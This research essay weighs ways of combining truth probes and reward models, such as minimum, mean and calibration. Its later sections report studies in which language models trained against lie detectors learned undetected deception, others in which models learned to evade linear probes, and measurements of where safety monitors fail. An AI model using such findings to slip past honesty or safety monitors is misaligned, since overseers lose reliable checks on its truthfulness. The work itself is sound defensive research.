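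4. Give each rule its own cut-off so that all of them accept 95 percent of the true easy statements. Otherwise the minimum would look cautious merely because its scores are lower.
5. On the harder statements, record what share of true and false ones each rule accepts. Compare the minimum with the mean, the median, an uncertainty penalty and the best single probe.
6. For each false statement, count how many probes accept it.

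With 2,000 false statements of each kind, a measured acceptance rate of 5 percent would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is small enough to detect differences that matter in practice.

The last step matters as much as the comparison of rules. If most of the falsehoods that get through score high on every probe, the developer needs different training data or a different language model. If they usually score low on one or two probes, taking the minimum can help reject them. The same count for true statements would show how many the minimum would wrongly reject.

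Repeating the experiment with ensembles whose probes differ in only one respect would show where useful differences come from. Eisenstein and colleagues did this for reward models. One version should use probes on several language models that all read the same statements. This is possible when the task is to check a given statement rather than to catch a particular model lying, and it is the only version in which the probes don't all depend on what one model has learned.

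## Whether probe scores can be compared, and what caution costs

Taking the minimum of several probe scores treats them as if they were on the same scale. If 0.6 from one probe means the same as 0.9 from another, the lower number is no reason for extra doubt. Even when the scales match, each added probe can make the rule reject more true statements, but never fewer.

### Offsets that training leaves free

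Preference training determines only differences in reward, so two reward models trained on the same data can have different offsets $C(x)$ on the same prompt $x$.

Suppose one model gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. The minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 5 to both of the second model's rewards does not change its preferences, but the minimums become 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. The mean favours B by one point either way. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean does not fix the problem, because with two models the result equals the minimum.

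The term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to training to remove this freedom is, for a preferred response $y^+$, a rejected response $y^-$ and a small weight $\eta$,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2.$$

Adding $C$ to both rewards changes their sum by $2C$ but doesn't change the fit, so training shifts the two rewards until they average about zero. A reward of zero then means roughly "as good as the responses that raters compared for this prompt" in every ensemble member. Models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free offset, so they don't need this fix. The same is true of supervised truth probes, because each training statement has its own label.

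However, labels fix a probe's offset only for statements like the labelled ones. In an unfamiliar context, a probe may score everything too high or too low. Hollinsworth and colleagues deal with this by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracting the probe's score for one reply from its score for the opposite reply. This cancels anything the context adds to both scores, but it doesn't correct differences in scale.

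### Inverse reward design and the reference point

The offset problem came up earlier in robot planning. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function with grass, dirt and a target in mind, and a robot that later encounters lava. The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A candidate reward function is probable if the written one would have produced behaviour that the candidate rates highly in the environment the designer had in mind. That environment had no lava, so candidates that penalize lava are as probable as candidates that don't.

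The robot samples several candidates, each with a weight vector $w_i$, and chooses the path $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along the path. This is the minimum rule applied to an ensemble of reward functions.

The result depends on where the features have their zero. Suppose the robot can take action $a_1$ or $a_2$, and someone shifts the features so that those of $a_2$ are all zero. Every candidate now values $a_2$ at 0. If even one candidate prefers $a_2$, the worst case for $a_1$ is negative and the robot chooses $a_2$. Putting the zero at $a_1$ instead can reverse the choice. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors conclude that "rewards need a reference point" and compare three:

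- The starting state is worth zero to every candidate, so the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree.
- The average features from the training environment are worth zero, so the robot falls back on familiar behaviour.
- Each candidate's score is measured against the total reward it sees on offer across all paths.

The training average worked best. The researchers think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparing with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

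They also found that taking a separate minimum at each step of the path was much more robust than taking one minimum for the whole path. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' objection to penalizing each response separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the small sample of candidates explains the difference. A single minimum for the path needs one candidate that gives suitably low rewards to every terrain, while separate minimums can rely on a different candidate for each terrain. A short list of truth probes may likewise contain no single probe that detects every kind of falsehood.

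### Rescaling one probe

Scale causes trouble even when the offsets agree. Take two probes whose raw scores, before squashing, are positive for "true":

| | Statement S | Statement T |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 2 | 3 |
| Probe B | 3 | 1 |
| Minimum | 2 (from A) | 1 (from B) |
| Probe B multiplied by 4 | 12 | 4 |
| New minimum | 2 (from A) | 3 (from A) |

Multiplying B's scores by 4 moves S from above T to below it in the ensemble's ranking. B no longer supplies the minimum for either statement, so the ensemble gives both the same scores as probe A alone. The multiplication does not affect B's AUROC or its accuracy with a cut-off at zero, so no check based on those would reveal the difference. Squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 does not prevent this reversal, since S gets 0.88 both before and after the multiplication, while T rises from 0.73 to 0.95.

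Real probes differ in scale for reasons that have little to do with truth. The length of a difference-in-means direction depends on how large the activations are at its layer. In logistic regression, if a direction separates the training statements perfectly, scaling up the weights always improves the fit, so the penalty on large weights determines the scale. Two developers who used identical data but different penalties would get probes with different levels of confidence.

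If the developer only wants a true-or-false verdict and every probe has a sound cut-off at zero, the probes don't need a common scale, because the minimum is positive exactly when every score is. Scale matters when the developer ranks statements, uses a stricter cut-off or reads the minimum as a probability. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn against the last of these. Many probes output a distance from a boundary, and squashing that distance into the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe can't tell true from false on that topic. In the second case, the minimum can't rise above about 0.5 for any statement on the topic, however high the other probes score it.

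### Putting the scores on one scale

A developer can try to bring the probes into line in several ways, each with its own assumption.

| Remedy | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Standardizing | Subtracts each probe's mean on a reference set and divides by its standard deviation | All probes should have equally spread scores |
| Ranks | Replaces a score with the share of reference statements that score lower | All probes order statements about equally well |
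| Platt scaling | Replaces a score $s$ with $\sigma(as+c)$, fitting $a$ and $c$ to labels | A given score means the same for new statements as for labelled ones |

Standardizing scores or converting them to ranks requires no labels, but both methods let a probe that detects very little count as much as a good one. This may be why equalizing the variances made Canavan and colleagues' ensembles worse. Ranks also discard how far apart two scores are. If nearly all the reference statements are true, some true statements must get very low ranks.

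Platt scaling uses evidence about truth to correct the scale (with $a$) and the offset (with $c$). This correction can change conclusions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether an algorithm's scores predict an impermissible trait, such as race, as well as the outcome they are meant to predict. For one model of law-school data, the result for race reversed after Platt scaling put both sets of predictions on the same scale.

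The best evidence on truth probes comes from medicine. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, fitted probes on four language models to judge answers to exam questions. They rewrote the questions and answers in several styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. The average gap between the probes' confidence and their accuracy was 0.341. Platt scaling, fitted on about 100 labelled statements, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits increasing steps instead of a smooth curve, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it needs more labels.

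An error of 0.135 is still large for the minimum rule, because two probes that are wrong by that much in opposite directions differ by 0.27 on a statement where they should agree. On one of the four models, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style, although changing the style lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.10. The same score therefore meant different things in different styles, even though the order of the statements stayed mostly the same.

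In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for a probe that detects violations of written rules. Its average AUROC was 0.728 on kinds of text they had left out of its calibration data, compared with 0.849 after calibration on each kind. But a cut-off carried over from other domains raised the false-alarm rate to 77–94 percent, so they recommend setting a new cut-off for each domain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that calibration varied between datasets, with the probes mostly scoring too low.

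A new cut-off may need very few labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On seven of twelve test sets, the share of positive cases differed from the training data, and the old cut-off was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Refitting the cut-off on eight labelled videos closed 92.7 percent of that gap. However, on these sets even the best cut-off beat always answering "not ready" by at most 2.8 points, so the gain from refitting came mostly from learning which answer was more common.

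Another option is to reweight the old labelled statements to resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this requires that similar inputs have the same chance of being positive in both sets, and that the old set include every kind of input found in the new one. The second condition fails for kinds of statement missing from the labelled set, which is where candidate probes disagree most.

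Calibration is also not enough by itself. On a set of statements that is half true, a probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but including it would cap every minimum at 0.5. When calibrated probes disagree, the minimum of their scores is not calibrated. Each probe's average score equals the share of true statements, and the minimum is never above any of the scores, so its average is too low. A developer who wants to report a probability would have to calibrate the minimum as well.

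### A statement and its negation

Suppose three probes score a statement 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, as in the earlier example, and each scores the negation at one minus that. The negation then gets 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80. The minimum is 0.20 for the statement and 0.10 for its negation, which add up to only 0.30. In general,

$$\min_i p_i + \min_i (1-p_i) = 1 - \big(\max_i p_i - \min_i p_i\big),$$

so the missing 0.70 is the distance between the highest and lowest scores. A low minimum therefore does not mean that the statement is probably false. It may only mean that the probes disagree.

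Philosophers and statisticians have a theory that represents a person's uncertainty by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a committee whose members each have an opinion. The lowest probability that any function in the set gives a claim is the claim's lower probability, here 0.20, and the highest is its upper probability, here 0.90. The upper probability equals one minus the lower probability of the claim's negation.

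Peter Walley, who developed much of this theory, connected it with betting. De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* sets out a version in which the lower value is the highest price at which someone would still want to buy a gamble. With these scores, a person would pay up to 0.20 for a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true, would sell one for 0.90 or more, and would do neither at prices in between.

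Real probes may not fit this theory, which assumes that the probabilities each probe in the ensemble gives to a statement and its negation add up to one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad see little evidence that language models encode truth so symmetrically, and Mishra and colleagues found that their probes systematically rejected correct sentences containing a negation. If a probe rejects both a statement and its negation, the two minimums add up to less than one even if every other probe agrees with it. The scoring formula of Burns and colleagues makes the scores for "Yes" and "No" add up to one, but it does so by averaging, which hides the inconsistency.

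### When to report the interval

The interval from the lowest to the highest score distinguishes cases that share a minimum. Scores of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 have the same minimum as 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, but the first set spans only 0.20 to 0.24. All three probes rate the statement as probably false, and its negation would pass with a minimum of 0.76. The second set spans 0.20 to 0.90, so it is sensible to report that the probes have not settled the question.

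The interval still doesn't show how the scores are distributed within it. Scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20 have the same interval as 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, although most are low in the first set and high in the second. A shared error can also produce a narrow interval in the wrong place. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) accepts that even full sets of probabilities may not be informative enough for some purposes.

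Some statements can't be classed as true or false from what a model learned in training, such as a claim about the location of an invented town. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that ordinary probes have to label even these "true" or "false". They train separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and use labelled data to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Several answers in the set indicate uncertainty, and an empty set indicates an unusual input. Unlike the interval, this method distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a lack of agreement.

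Whether the lower end is enough depends on what someone will do with the score. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give conditions under which a person ranks actions by their worst expected utility over a set $C$ of probability functions:

$$V(f) = \min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big[u(f)\big].$$

This minimum applies to the value of an action, not to the probability of a statement. For the statement "this drug is safe", the lowest score is 0.20, and using it is cautious because it gives the worst case for giving the drug. For the statement "this drug is dangerous", the lowest score is 0.10, so a developer who accepts only statements with a high minimum would dismiss the warning. The cautious choice for that statement is the highest score, 0.80.

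The payoffs determine the verdict too. With the same three probes:

- If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, accepting the statement is worth at least 0.20 and rejecting it at least 0.10. Maxmin expected utility accepts the statement, although its minimum score is far below 0.5.
- If accepting a falsehood costs 4, the worst case for accepting is $0.2 - 0.8\times 4 = -3$, and rejection wins.
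- If asking a person is worth 0.5 whatever the truth, asking wins in both cases.

Accepting a claim only when its lowest probe score is above 0.5 matches maxmin expected utility if acting on a truth gains as much as acting on a falsehood loses, and doing nothing is neutral. The lowest score is then enough. The highest score is also needed if wrongly rejecting a truth does harm of its own, if the question could be asked about either the claim or its negation, or if someone can investigate further.

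### The price of each extra probe

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as lava, so it would pass up a giant pot of gold. Similarly, taking the lowest score from several truth probes can reject true statements.

Suppose each probe rejects 5 percent of true statements and passes 20 percent of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, $k$ probes together reject $1-0.95^k$ of the true statements and pass $0.2^k$ of the false ones. If they all make the same mistakes, the rates stay at 5 and 20 percent for any $k$. The table gives percentages for these two cases and for an intermediate one, where half of each probe's mistakes are on statements that every probe gets wrong and the rest are independent.

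| Probes | Independent: true doubted | Independent: false passed | Half shared: true doubted | Half shared: false passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 0.03 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 40.1 | under 0.001 | 24.8 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 64.2 | under 0.001 | 42.0 | 10.0 |

In the half-shared case, the second probe provides nearly all the benefit, but each further probe rejects more truths. Going from three probes to five stops another 0.1 percent of falsehoods and rejects another 4.6 percent of truths. If true and false statements are equally common, the change is worthwhile only if accepting a falsehood is nearly 40 times as bad as rejecting a truth.

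Lowering the cut-offs can reduce the number of true statements wrongly rejected. Each of five independent probes can reject only about 1 percent of true statements if together they are to reject 5 percent. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for true and false statements, each probe then passes 43 percent of falsehoods instead of 20, and all five together pass 1.5 percent. That is still far better than one probe's 20 percent, but much of the minimum's apparent advantage came from being stricter. The mean of the five scores, with its cut-off also set to reject 5 percent of true statements, passes only about 0.005 percent of falsehoods.

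The number of candidates matters most when some of them are useless. If $k$ scores are pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them exceed $t$ is $(1-t)^k$, and the expected minimum is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^k\,dt = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If the candidate probes' scores are independent noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest score averages 0.17 for five probes and 0.05 for twenty. The chance that all the scores exceed 0.5 is 3 percent for five and about one in a million for twenty, so with many such probes the lowest score will be low for almost any statement, true or false. Checks on familiar statements would remove a probe that is noise everywhere, but not one that is accurate on those statements and noise on a new topic.

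By the same formula, a low minimum may mean little. The minimum of three noise scores is 0.20 or less 49 percent of the time, and the minimum of twenty is that low 99 percent of the time. Interpreting a minimum therefore requires knowing how many probes it was taken over.

### Measured false alarms

If we treat a low truth score as an alarm, taking the minimum raises an alarm whenever any probe does. Engineers call this the OR rule. *ReAP* (2026), which monitors robots for failures, notes that if two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the OR rule guarantees only that their combined rate is at most $2\alpha$.

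Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how close real detectors come to that limit. The study covered seven monitors that flag harmful requests, of which four were text classifiers and three read a language model's activations. Karne set each to flag 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts. Under the OR rule, the 21 pairs flagged between 1.5 and 1.9 percent of the prompts. If false alarms were independent, each pair would flag 1.99 percent.

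The pair most like two truth probes, a linear probe and an attention probe on the same model, wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of prompts. Both probes must therefore have been wrong on the same prompt about 0.4 percent of the time, some 40 times as often as if their errors were independent. Even so, adding the second probe raised the false-alarm rate by more than half.

Karne also held each pair's combined false-alarm rate to 1 percent by giving both monitors the same percentile cut-off on the harmless prompts. This applies the minimum rule to ranks, although the target is harmfulness rather than falsehood. The table counts how many of 344 harmful requests got through. The language model refused these requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Latent Guard and the two probes read activations, while the other named monitors read text.

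| Pair | Better monitor alone | OR rule | Average of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, attention probe | 259 | 276 | 232 |
| Attention probe, Latent Guard | 259 | 250 | 243 |
| Linear probe, Latent Guard | 261 | 261 | 241 |
| WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 163 | 133 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 177 | 219 | 296 |

For the two probes, the OR rule did worse than the attention probe alone, and averaging did better. Averaging missed fewer requests than the OR rule in 13 of the 21 pairs. It missed more in all six pairs that included Llama Guard 3, which missed 321 requests by itself and pulled down the average. So averaging did better than the OR rule when the monitors were of similar quality, but worse when one was weak. Under the OR rule, no pair beat the best single monitor, which missed 153 requests, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

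Part of the reason is that recall can fall steeply when a detector has to raise fewer false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting agents that falsify information caught 56.8 percent of cases at a 2 percent false-alarm rate but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. If a developer split a 2 percent allowance evenly between this probe and an equally good one, they would catch 37.8 percent of cases even if they never caught the same one, well below the 56.8 percent that one probe catches with the whole allowance.

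Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm corresponds to taking the highest truth score, and has the opposite effect to the OR rule, which needs only one. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the OR rule caught every failure but very often raised false alarms, while requiring both detectors caught 91 percent of failures with far fewer false alarms. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor on a language model's internal features with a hand-written rule. Requiring both removed all false alarms without missing anything, and the OR rule did no better than the internal monitor alone. The OR rule is worth its false alarms only when each detector catches cases that the other misses.

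A change in the kind of text can raise the false-alarm rate more than adding a monitor does. When Karne applied the same 1 percent cut-offs to harmless prompts from a different source, single monitors flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 percent of them, more than any pair had flagged on the original prompts.

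## Whether anything selects for high scores

Nearly all the evidence for taking the minimum comes from experiments in which an offline policy, best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning searched for high scores. A truth probe may face no such search, since a developer can simply read its score on a statement that nobody wrote or picked with the probe in mind, and stop there. How far the ensemble results apply to probes therefore depends partly on how people use the scores.

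### The optimizer's curse

If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high, even when every estimate is unbiased, because an estimate is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The same effect makes critics overestimate the value of the actions a policy prefers.

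With three equally good options and independent errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate despite the errors. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The best option is chosen 73 percent of the time in the first case and 98 percent in the second.

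Their remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing the options. If true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors have variance $s^2$, the adjusted estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m).$$

When the two variances are equal, the adjustment halves every estimate's distance from the mean. The winner's adjusted estimate is then right on average, however many options there were. But the adjustment requires knowing how much the options' true values differ, and someone comparing truth probes on an unfamiliar topic usually doesn't know that.

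### One hundred equally good answers

Suppose there are 100 options, all truly worth 0, and each estimator's errors are independent across options and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all 100 of an estimator's errors are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{100}$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This equals one half when $\Phi(x) = 0.9931$, so the median highest score is 2.46.

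Averaging five independent estimators reduces the standard deviation of the error to $1/\sqrt5$ and the winner's median score to 1.10. The minimum of five exceeds $x$ only if all five do, which has probability $(1-\Phi(x))^5$. Setting this equal to 0.0069 gives a median winning score of 0.33. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of options.

| Options | One estimator | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
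|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 1.43 | 0.73 |

With no selection, a single estimator and the mean are unbiased, but the minimum is too low by 1.16 on average. This is slightly more than the minimum's median error, because its distribution has a longer lower tail.

The winner's score is least inflated under the minimum because the minimum starts too low. Going from 1 option to 100 still raises the winner's typical score more under the minimum, which is noisier, than under the mean (about 1.5 compared with 1.10). The low start and the inflation from selection happen to cancel at about 22 options, but lowering every score equally doesn't help in choosing between options.

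If the five estimators share all their errors, they give identical scores, and the winner's median is 2.46 under every rule. If they share half of the error variance, the median is about 1.9 for the mean and 1.2 for the minimum. In this example, a shared error is as likely to be negative as positive, so without selection it makes a score less accurate but doesn't inflate it on average. Selecting for high scores turns it into a systematic overestimate.

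### Reading a score once

When a statement was not selected for its probe score, there is no optimizer's curse to offset, so the gains from taking the minimum in best-of-n, reinforcement learning and offline control are not evidence for taking it here. The relevant results come from unselected inputs, such as Guo and colleagues' results on layer probes and Karne's on safety monitors, and they mostly favour averaging. Gleave and Irving also found a weak link between disagreement and error in a setting without optimization.

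A developer can select for high scores without intending to, for example by scoring 1,000 claims and acting on the ten with the highest scores. A fixed cut-off also selects for high scores, since a falsehood that passes has probably been overrated. However, the share of falsehoods that pass doesn't grow with the number of statements scored.

A more worrying kind of selection comes from the language model's earlier training. If human raters rewarded the model for answers they believed, and the candidate probes partly track human belief, then training favoured the falsehoods that the probes overrate, even though it never used a probe.

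One recent experiment suggests that ordinary reward training need not make a probe unreliable. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the verdict "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only with a certificate that a program could check. When an unproved "derivable" brought more reward than attempting a certificate, the model often ended up calling nearly everything derivable. On the easier version of the task, a linear probe that was fitted before this training and not used in the reward still tracked the truth after the model's answers had collapsed. The result comes from a small model and a synthetic task, so it is weak evidence about training on human approval, where raters and probes may share mistakes.

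If a probe fails after training, the cause may be the probe itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that people tend to take a below-chance AUROC as a sign that the model has learned to hide what it knows, which assumes that the probe measured truth in the first place.

### When a false assurance costs more than a false doubt

Someone who only reads scores may still want to be cautious. Wrongly telling an engineer that a valve is closed can do far more harm than wrongly telling them to check it. On this view, the stakes are a reason to report pessimistically even if nothing is optimizing for high scores.

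The costs determine how sure one has to be. Let $p$ be the probability that the statement is true, $A$ the cost of a false assurance and $D$ the cost of a false doubt. Accepting the statement has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$, and doubting it has an expected cost of $pD$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)A < pD, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{A}{A+D}.$$

If a false assurance and a false doubt are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.95 if a false assurance is 19 times as bad, and to 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

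A third option, such as asking a person, which incurs a loss of $H$, divides the range of $p$ into three. Accepting beats asking when $p > 1 - H/A$, and doubting beats asking when $p < H/D$. With $A = 19$, $D = 1$ and $H = 0.5$, accepting is best above about 0.97, doubting is best below 0.5, and asking is best in between. This is close to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for when a classifier should decline to answer. Bottman and Oblomkov use a reversed version to predict when training teaches a model to bluff.

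The derivation supports applying a strict cut-off to a good estimate of $p$, rather than reporting the lowest of several estimates. Taking the minimum lowers the estimate without regard to the stakes, so the discount would be the same for a trivia question as for a valve. If the developer has no reason to trust one probe over another and treats each score as a possible value of $p$, the sensible estimate is the mean of the scores.

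In practice the two rules converge when the stakes are high. No score can exceed 1, so if the mean of $k$ scores is at least $t$, the lowest of them is at least

$$1 - k(1-t).$$

If the mean score of three probes must reach 0.95, every probe must score the statement at 0.85 or more. With five probes and a threshold of 0.99, every probe must score it at 0.95 or more. A strict threshold on the mean therefore lets a single low score reject a statement, much as a threshold on the minimum does. At a threshold of 0.6, however, the earlier scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20 pass on the mean but not on the minimum.

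The remaining argument for the minimum is that the mean may estimate $p$ poorly. Probes that agree on familiar statements can all be badly calibrated on new ones, and if false assurances are harmful enough, a developer may prefer a rule that needs only one probe to be right. This seems reasonable to me for a short list of well-checked probes, but it's a judgement about unmeasured risk, and none of the experiments on optimized scores tests it.

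### Choosing among answers by their scores

A developer can also have a model write many answers and keep the one that the probes score highest. This is best-of-n with probes in place of the reward model, so the best-of-n results apply directly, including the decline at large n and the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the mean usually did slightly better than the minimum. The one-step guarantee of Jin and colleagues also applies, but results about pessimistic training targets don't, because no estimate is used as a training target for another.

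Drawing more samples changes which of a probe's errors matter. If $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by about $nU^{n-1}$. For an answer at the 90th percentile, the factor is 3.9 with 10 samples and 0.003 with 100. For one at the 99th percentile, it is 9 with 10 samples and 37 with 100. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this weighting to show that best-of-n amplifies any bad behaviour that is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are false, but 60 percent of the highest-scoring 1 percent are. Choosing among a few samples may reduce the share of false answers, but choosing among thousands will push it towards 60 percent. AUROC would hardly reveal this, because it averages over all the answers.

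Taking the minimum score can help a lot here if the probes make different mistakes. Suppose the model can't answer a question, so all 100 of its samples are false, and each probe passes 5 percent of them at random. A single probe will pass at least one false answer 99 percent of the time. Requiring two independent probes to pass the same answer cuts this to 22 percent, and requiring three cuts it to 1 percent. But if half of each probe's mistakes are on answers that every probe wrongly passes, the figure stays above 90 percent however many probes the developer adds.

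Good calibration gives some protection, but only if it holds for the specific question being answered. Answers that score 0.9 may be correct nine times in ten across all questions and still be wrong nearly every time on questions where the other 99 answers score 0.1.

Tests with real probes have gone fairly well so far. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a probe's sycophancy score from the reward and found that best-of-n then chose less sycophantic responses. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to pick the best correction or retraction of a doubtful claim. The share of successful repairs kept rising up to 256 samples, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the same language model graded the repairs in words. They saw no decline of the kind that reward models show, though 256 samples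 is a modest search compared with the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used.

A smaller test shows why such gains need to be compared with a simple baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe chose among four answers to each question and was right on 34 of 39 questions, while random choice would be expected to get 23. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final line, was right on 35. When every answer had a readable conclusion, the probe got 27 of 32 and the surface selector got 24, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the probe was better.

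### Training a model on the scores

Training searches harder than best-of-n, which uses more compute with every sample. In the experiments in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reaching the far end of the attainable range took almost 10,000 samples per prompt. Training does the search once, and the trained model then produces high-scoring answers every time. The relevant ensemble results for training are those from reinforcement learning, including the finding that the mean, the minimum and the penalty all worked better with a KL penalty.

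Those results assume that training can change only the text. This holds when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, and so is in effect a reward model. If the probe reads the model being trained, training can also change the activations, so a statement's score may rise even though the statement stays the same. This has no equivalent in reward-model ensembles or critics.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran the most systematic study of training with a lie detector. Each of their 65,000 examples has a system prompt containing some facts, a user question about them, a truthful response and a deceptive one. They fitted a linear detector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 5 percent of the data. Simulated labellers preferred the lie 73 percent of the time when the detector missed it, and strongly preferred the truth when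 the detector caught it. The detector influenced only these labels, which left an incentive to tell undetected lies.

The study compared two ways of training on the labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of responses. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows three of the resulting models.

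| Method | Lies the detector caught (%) | Deceptive responses after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 | 8 |
| GRPO | 57 | 93 |
| DPO | 82 | 15 |

Under GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. More than 85 percent of responses were then deceptive, and nearly all of them passed the detector. Under DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong KL penalty kept models trained with GRPO honest, while a weak penalty led to about 90 percent undetected deception. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 percent. Model size, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, had no clear effect.

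Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, training on fixed data, regularizing strongly towards an honest model, and keeping some monitors out of training. They used one dataset and a starting model that was already fairly honest, so the exact thresholds may not hold for other models or datasets.

They didn't test several detectors together, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much taking the minimum could help. One detector caught about 68 percent of lies at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate and 91 percent at 1 percent. With two such detectors at the stricter setting, taking the lower truth score would catch 90 percent of lies if their misses were independent and 79 percent if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The false-alarm rate would be at most 0.2 percent. Both catch rates are above the range where GRPO produced deceptive models,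 but they are estimates for lies before training, which would favour lies that both detectors miss.

The closest test of training a model against a minimum score takes the minimum over token positions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade ordinary linear probes, while attention probes and probes that take the highest score over all tokens kept working. Taking the highest lie score over tokens is the same as taking the lowest truth score, so this result gives some support for using the minimum. The support is limited because the scores come from one probe at many positions rather than from several probes.

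### Results with probes as the reward

Wehner and Fritz trained a 1-billion-parameter model to be less toxic, using either one probe or the average of ten to decide which responses to prefer. The probes' directions were quite different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Afterwards they tested probes not used in the training and probes refitted on the trained model.

| Preferences from | Toxic responses (%) | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
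|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Mean of ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untrained model was toxic 23 percent of the time. Ten probes reduced toxicity no more than one did, but they left it easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz ran each method once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so a gap of a few points isn't meaningful. When they instead added the probe's score to the loss, so that gradients passed through the probe, one probe and ten gave the same toxicity. Here, using the probes in turn worked better than averaging them. They didn't test taking the most pessimistic score.

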